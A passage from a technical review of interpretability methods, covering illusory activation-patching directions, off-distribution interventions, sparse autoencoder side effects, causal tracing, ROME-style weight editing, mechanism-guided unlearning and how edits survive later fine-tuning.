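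However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction, so it can't distinguish that direction from the accepted one. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than the accepted one. The objection to the test therefore still holds, at least for this network, where the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer. In a real MLP the output matrix uses 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions, as it did in the IOI experiment.

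A deeper difficulty is that the same network has more than one valid description. In the $(c, d)$ example, the output can also be written as

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + d) - \tfrac{1}{2}(c - d)$$

Both terms track the feature on every prompt, and they cancel. The patch along $(1,1)$ changes $c + d$ but not $c - d$, so the output changes. On this description, the patch stops two active signals from cancelling rather than activating a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that rotating the axes of their toy network swaps the roles of the genuine and illusory directions.

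They still think cancellation is the less likely explanation for the MLP. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and the random-weight experiment produced the effect without any trained signals. Their argument also implies that every MLP between two communicating components has such a direction, and it would be surprising if all these MLPs took part in the task. They concede that any particular MLP could still take part, and that they have no definition of the true explanation. Their case also assumes that components are meaningful units, since a rotation that mixed the MLP's neurons with the residual stream could make the direction look genuine.

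Wu and colleagues also dispute whether there was much of an effect to explain. When they reproduced the experiment, patching the MLP flipped about 4% of answers, while patching the residual stream flipped about 70%. They regard 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since their own work with DAS routinely gives much higher figures. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction even when the model's output barely changes. If the right answer's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 in a choice between two answers, the logit difference falls by 50% but the model still chooses the same answer.

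GPT-2 small isn't close to undecided on IOI, though the warning about percentages is fair. Its average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% fall from that average leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Counting flipped answers can also miss real contributions. Wu and colleagues flipped 0% of answers when they trained a direction inside head 8.6 alone, yet this S-inhibition head has the largest NIE of all 144 heads when the corrupted prompts use unrelated names.

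Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL that made the model give the answer to a different factual prompt, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on others. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return one stored answer, and that many directions could do so. The experiment still shows that a successful patch doesn't locate a fact, but not what DAS would find with a proper training set.

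The remaining disagreement is mostly about interpretation, since nobody disputes that patching the MLP direction changes the output. "Illusion" seems a fair word for the further inference that the MLP carries name position to the name movers in ordinary runs, because patching the whole MLP between the same prompts slightly raises the logit difference instead of lowering it. Researchers still have no agreed way to tell a dormant pathway from two cancelling signals. The two sides overlap, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) lists Atticus Geiger, who also signed the reply, as a co-author of a 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

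*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). The size of a learned direction's effect is therefore a poor estimate of how much the feature contributes in ordinary runs, even when the direction is sound.

### Activations that no prompt produces

In the $(c, d)$ example, no prompt produces the activation $(0, 1)$. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often create such activations, and that how these activations affect a conclusion depends on what the researcher claims.

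Patching makes departures from the natural distribution hard to avoid. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Replacing the second coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with that of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with its sides along the patched coordinates contains every such combination of its points. They also found departures with three methods in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to patch. They stress that these departures don't make the methods' results wrong.

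When a patch produces an unusual activation, the departure is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if $Wv = 0$ for the next weight matrix $W$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, however unusual $h + v$ is. Similarly, if two features vary together but the network uses only the sign of one of them, a patch may pair values that never occur together without changing the output. The same departure could still mislead a researcher who makes a claim about a step inside the computation.

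Harmful departures activate hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build a small network with three units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive. The network predicts class A if the total is positive.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
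| Class A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, plus the average difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, plus the average difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, turns both class B cases into class A. The patch appears equally successful in both, but in the first case it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, while in the second it works through unit 1, as a natural class A input does.

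A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, whose score depends on a context value. After the first of these patches, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, by their formula, it answers C only above 1.25. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss the change, and testing every context is impossible in practice.

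### Keeping patches close to natural activations

Their remedy adds a penalty to the search for a direction. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the intended combination of feature values. If $\hat{h}$ is the patched activation and $h_{CL}$ is this average, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{CL}\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

In the $(c, d)$ example, the natural activation for $c = +1$ is $(1, 0)$. The misleading patch gives $(0, 1)$, with a penalty of 1, while patching $c$ alone gives the natural activation, with a penalty of −0.5. With enough weight on the penalty, a search would select $c$ and correctly find no effect on the output.

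In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. In a synthetic task, training with a version of the penalty alone cut the average distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of patches succeeded with either training method. The resulting directions also worked better on classes outside the training set. Across 30 synthetic runs, distance from the natural distribution explained 73% of the variance in success on those classes, though this is a correlation in a very simple setting.

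Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones, and that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. The method also needs examples with known feature values. As another safeguard, they suggest projecting patched activations onto the region between natural ones, but in their own network this produces another unnatural state. The projection gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, midway between the two class A activations, where all three units are inactive and the total is 0. No natural class A input has a total of 0.

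Natural activations may also lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) moved a model's activations to change its estimate of a distribution's mean. Moving them in a straight line gave predictions far from the intended distribution, while moving them along the curve kept the predictions much closer to it.

Several recent studies check for off-distribution effects, using controls that rule out different things. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compared its chosen direction with random directions of matched size, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. This control can't rule out a dormant pathway, because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions will hardly overlap with the direction that activates one.

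*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within about 10% of theirs. Patching changed the activations by similar amounts at a neighbouring token position but had a markedly different effect there, which is good evidence against general disruption. But similarity alone is weak evidence that a state is natural. If we add a constant third coordinate of 10 to the $(c, d)$ example, the misleading patch changes $(-1, 0, 10)$ to $(0, 1, 10)$. The two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.990, which is higher than the 0.980 between the two natural activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that, in general, patching along one direction never moves an activation further than patching the whole vector does, so a dormant pathway can open without an unusually large change.

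Another approach chooses directions by how independent they are, as in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025). In the $(c, d)$ example, $c + d$ and $c - d$ always have the same value, so a method that selects for independence would reject that pair and separate $c$ from $d$. The paper argues that values from independent parts can be recombined fairly freely without creating unnatural activations. This holds only to the extent that the method achieves independence, and features that always occur together give it little basis for separating them.

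### Side effects on correlated features

Sparse autoencoders learn features without a target behaviour, and researchers increasingly patch or steer these features. This avoids selecting directions for their effect on the output, but the features can still mix concepts that occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial data with five known features, one of them correlated with the other four. An average of 2.0 features were active at a time, but the autoencoder could use only 1.8. Its directions for the four features then also contained some of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation. This mixing did not occur when the features were uncorrelated.

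Patching one of these mixed directions would also change the fifth feature, even if the researcher had correctly labelled the direction by its main feature. Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has this fault.

Clean directions would not remove every side effect, because later layers may combine the features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) distinguishes two desirable properties. If two features are disjoint, the effect of steering both follows from the effects of steering each alone. If they are independent, steering one concept doesn't change how the model uses the other. The paper also tests the common assumption that a single autoencoder feature can represent a concept. With one standard type of autoencoder, predictions of simple concepts were still improving even with 10 to 50 features. A patch to one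 feature may therefore change only part of the intended concept while also affecting others.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measured how consistent the effect of steering a feature was across contexts and how much steering it changed other features. Feature statistics collected with little compute before any steering could predict these side effects to some extent. However, the useful statistics differed between models and between autoencoders, so a researcher who changes either has to measure the side effects again before trusting the prediction.

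## Editing weights at a located site

A patch lasts for one run, so a researcher who wants to correct or remove a fact permanently has to change the network's weights. The component with the largest patching effect is the natural place to start, but tests on factual knowledge have mostly contradicted the assumption that it is also the best place to make a lasting change. Some ways of locating a mechanism have done better than others.

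### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. They corrupted a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, "The Space Needle". They then restored the hidden state at one token and layer to its clean value and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" this recovered, which is a PIE. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

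Meng and colleagues then restored hidden states while holding the MLPs at that token at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept it. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention later copies these to the end of the prompt. Zhang and Nanda found a much lower peak when they swapped words instead of adding noise, so the size of the peak depends on the noise.

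### Rewriting one fact in an MLP

To test whether these MLPs store facts, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the output matrix $W$ of a single MLP. They treat $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$ (the activations of the MLP's neurons) into a value $v = Wk$ (the MLP's output). To get a subject's key, $k_*$, they place 50 random texts before the subject and average the keys at its last token. They then use gradient descent to find a new value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a".

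The edited matrix has to return $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise change the stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records how strongly keys vary in each direction, estimated from Wikipedia text. The change is a column multiplied by a row, which is why it has rank one. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by any other key $k$ shows what the edit does to other inputs:

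$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject. If $k_* = (1,1)$ and $C$ is the identity matrix, another subject with $k = (1,0)$ receives half of the change. If the first direction is more common in ordinary text, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, the fraction falls to 1/10. The edit therefore concentrates on whatever is unusual about the edited subject's key, but it still affects every input whose key gives a nonzero fraction.

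Meng and colleagues tested ROME on the CounterFact dataset by replacing true answers with false ones. After editing, the false answer was more probable than the true one for 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on every edited statement, but the true answer was then more probable for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

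Edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of the tracing results. They also noted that an edit works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so the reverse statement requires a separate edit.

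### Does tracing predict the best layer?

The results of tracing and editing agreed when averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they also agree for individual facts. If tracing finds the weights that store a fact, an edit to that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is largest.

They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success by the rewrite score,

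$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as possible. For tracing, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and measured what share of the lost probability returned.

At layer 6, ROME's default layer for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. They then fitted regressions to find how much of the variance in rewrite scores each variable explains:

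| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds 0.1 percentage points.

The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from the last layer doing worse than the others. When nearly every edit succeeds, no measure could predict success much better. Hase and colleagues provide stronger evidence from experiments where success varied more, using three more editing methods and four more tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They found the same pattern with GPT-2 XL, with a second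 dataset, and with scores based on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects.

Tracing was most useful in a task designed to imitate it, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer even when the subject was noisy. In that task, with fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance, which is statistically significant but too little to guide the choice of layer.

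Despite this result, causal tracing still has some use for editing. Hase and colleagues point out that ROME works better at the subject's last token, which tracing had highlighted, than at other tokens. Tracing results averaged across facts also led Meng and colleagues to layers where editing works well. But a fact's own tracing results do not show which layer to edit for that fact.

### Why an edit can succeed where tracing finds nothing

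Tracing restores a value that the layer produces in an ordinary run on one prompt, whereas an edit changes the function that the layer computes on every prompt. When editing, the researcher can choose any layer output that leads to the new answer, including one that no prompt would produce.

Suppose the MLP in layer 15 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris", and the MLP in layer 6 adds nothing. With the subject corrupted, both add 0. Restoring layer 15 recovers 4, and restoring layer 6 recovers 0, so tracing correctly finds that layer 15 supplies the fact. Now compare two edits, assuming that layer 15 doesn't respond to a change in layer 6:

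| Edit | Layer 6 | Layer 15 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 | Seattle |
| At layer 15 | 0 | −6 | −6 | Paris |
| At layer 6 | −10 | 4 | −6 | Paris |

Both edits get the same rewrite score. The edit at layer 6 overrides the fact without removing it, because layer 15 still supplies "Seattle". If a new prompt or later training weakens the contribution from layer 6, the old answer can return.

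Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. Meng and colleagues had cited contrary evidence that layer order makes little difference, and conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact. If that conjecture is right, a successful edit at one of these layers is poor evidence that the model stored the original fact there.

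### Truthfulness in random heads

A natural control is to make the same edit at a randomly chosen site. Wang and Veitch (2025) did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They followed an earlier study that had trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, selected the 16 heads whose probes best separated true from false answers, and pushed those heads' outputs in the direction of true answers.

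With this simple intervention, the 16 selected heads did much better than random sets of 16. But the comparison favoured the selected heads. The activations used to choose them also supplied the direction of the push, so a head with a poor probe would probably get a poor direction too.

Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best possible edit at each site. They gave the model pairs of true and false answers and trained it to prefer the true ones, allowing only a rank-one change to the output matrix of each attention layer. For layer $l$, the change to the residual stream is

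$$\langle a^l, o^l \rangle \sum_h W_h^l b_h^l$$

where $o^l$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $a^l$ determines the strength of the edit, and $b_h^l$ is what the edit adds through head $h$. Setting $b_h^l$ to zero for every other head confines the edit to the chosen ones.

The best edits to the 16 selected heads made the model about as truthful and informative as editing all the heads, but the best edits to random sets of 16 were often just as good. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five matched the edit to the whole model, and none of those five had a high probe accuracy.

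In the single-head edit, only $b$ is confined to the chosen head. The edit's strength, determined through $a$, can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. The choice of head still matters, since 19 of the 24 heads did not match the full edit. Because the study began with probes and a broad behaviour, it doesn't test whether patching can locate a specific fact. But it does give a clear counterexample to the inference that a site must encode a behaviour because a small edit there controls it.

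### Three claims about an edited site

A successful edit may seem to support three different claims about its site, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The site can change the behaviour | An edit there succeeds |
| The site normally produces the behaviour | Its ordinary values make a difference in ordinary runs |
| No other site can change the behaviour | The best edit at every other site fails |

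An edit establishes the first claim directly. That is all a developer needs for many practical purposes, such as correcting one answer without disturbing others. For these purposes, comparing edit success rates across layers is a better way to choose where to edit than tracing.

Evidence for the second claim has to come from noising and denoising with values from matched prompts, and from joint ablations if the site may have backups. The edit itself provides little evidence, because its values come from a search for values that work. In the table of the two edits above, the first claim holds for layer 6 but the second does not.

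Editing experiments seldom test the third claim, and both studies found evidence against it for the behaviours they examined. ROME succeeded at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried, and Wang and Veitch found several heads that worked equally well when edited individually. Wang and Veitch note that monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require the third claim to hold, or at least the site to be necessary.

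Removing a fact also requires that no site other than the edited one supplies it. A test of removal therefore has to check whether the old answer can still be recovered after the edit, which the rewrite score does not measure.

### Unlearning guided by a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) mainly tested whether old answers returned, and reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They divide factual recall into a lookup stage, in which early and middle MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream, and an extraction stage, in which later heads and MLPs turn this information into an answer. They argue that methods that score components only by their effect on the output tend to find the extraction stage. Editing that stage would block one way of expressing the fact but leave the information available to be expressed in other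 ways.

They located the lookup stage in two ways. For the sports that athletes play, they trained probes at each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose sharply, roughly layers 2 to 8. CounterFact has too many possible answers to train probes on, so they used path patching. They first found the components with a large direct effect on the answer, then patched the paths from MLPs to these components and selected the MLPs with the largest effects along those paths.

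They then fine-tuned only the selected weights in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the results with those from other selections of weights. The next table shows how accurately a model still identifies basketball players' sport after an attempt to make it forget this. Lower accuracy is better in both columns.

| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
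| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| All components | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Attribution patching seemed to work perfectly until the question changed format, which is good evidence that a model can stop giving an answer while keeping the knowledge behind it. The table is weaker evidence for the lookup MLPs in particular, because training all the MLPs or the whole model had already reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four sports. Training random components failed even on the original prompt, possibly because Guo and colleagues reused the settings tuned for causal tracing.

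The advantage was clearer when the edits gave 16 or 64 athletes a new sport. In multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup MLPs gave the new sport more often than any alternative did, by a margin of over 40%. Editing the lookup MLPs also did best in multiple-choice questions on CounterFact.

To test whether the old knowledge could return, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. Accuracy on the other half rose to as much as 63% when causal tracing had guided the edit, but to only about 20% when the edit targeted the lookup MLPs. These figures come from the athlete task alone. On CounterFact, the old answers did not return after any method's edits, and when the edit reassigned all the players of one sport, relearning was too easy to be informative. In an appendix, they describe several baselines as competitive in the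 relearning test, including training all the weights and training random ones. The test is therefore better evidence for choosing the lookup stage over the sites that causal tracing found than for localising edits at all.

Probes trained on other athletes gave similar results. In early layers, the probes could still decode the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching. They were least able to decode it after edits to the lookup MLPs. This is partly due to the design, since an edit can't affect the layers before it and the output-based methods mostly chose later layers. For athletes, the researchers had also chosen the lookup MLPs by where probes began to succeed, so a probe is not an independent test.

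These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who asked which layer makes a new answer easiest to write, whereas Guo and colleagues asked which edit prevents the old answer from returning. Guo and colleagues' results for causal tracing are as discouraging as the earlier ones.

### Private data in known weights

All of these studies lack an independent record of where a model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created one by controlling where the models stored facts during training. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They designated three groups to be forgotten and three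 to be kept.

Boglioni and colleagues then used three current unlearning methods to remove the data. They measured precision as the probability that a weight assigned to the forgotten groups would show more sign of modification than one of the other weights. A method that ignored location would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise of the three scored 0.515, while a method given the right weights and restricted to them scored 0.915. The less precise method still suppressed the addresses nearly as well as the restricted one.

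They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's data and counted how many of 100 forgotten people's details resurfaced. The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses. But for phone numbers and licences, the method that had scored 0.515 resisted the attack equally well, and another imprecise method leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Precision appears to help, but imprecise edits can sometimes be just as durable.

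TheAI placement of the data also limits what we can conclude from the low scores. Because they scattered the assigned weights at random, no layer or MLP was a better target than another, and a method that selects whole components had little chance of finding them. They also didn't run causal tracing. For the one method of the three that derives from ROME, they chose early and middle layers based on earlier work. The experiment shows the value of knowing the location, if there is one, but it doesn't test how well patching finds the sites that ordinary training creates.

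Factors other than location also affect how cleanly a model can forget. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and the unlearning algorithms the same. With all three algorithms, models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate from the rest lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

### Edits under later fine-tuning

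Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it, usually on unrelated data. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether edits survive this in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The results varied widely. In GPT-J, full fine-tuning on commonsense questions lowered the success rate of 1,000 edits made with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, only from 99.1% to 98.7%. In Llama 2, a lighter form of fine-tuning lowered the success rate of 1,000 edits made with another method, AlphaEdit, from 93% to 50%.

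A model that loses an edit doesn't necessarily return to its original answer. In one example, the model's original answer for an employee's location was Paris, an edit changed it to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning it was London.

The most informative experiment varied which layers the fine-tuning could change. The figures below are for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits and give the share of prompts on which the new answer was more probable than the old one. (Cheng and colleagues label the model Llama 2, but the figures match their results for GPT-2 XL.)

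| Layers fine-tuned after the edit | Edited statement | Rephrased statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| All | 90.6% | 77.0% |
| Only the edited layers | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Only the other layers | 60.3% | 54.4% |

In the last row, the edited weights have not changed since the edit, yet the edit fails about 40% of the time, and more often when the statement is rephrased. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers requires larger changes to each, which disrupts the coordination between layers that an edit relies on.

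ROME's formula suggests how that could happen for edits of this general kind. An edit confined to one matrix still depends on the rest of the network. The edited matrix returns the new value only for the subject's key, which earlier layers produce. If fine-tuning changes those layers, the key changes too, and the matrix may return only part of the new value. If fine-tuning changes later layers, they may respond to the value differently.

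By contrast, *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that leaving the edited layer out of later fine-tuning, and training layers farther from it, helped preserve edits. The difference may arise because the study inserted facts using ROME and fine-tuning of particular layers, whereas AlphaEdit spreads its changes over several layers. The study also found that edited facts survive fine-tuning less well than facts from the original training. It suggests that this is because a model learns the original facts from many phrasings and stores them across several layers, while an edit concentrates a fact in the layer it modifies.
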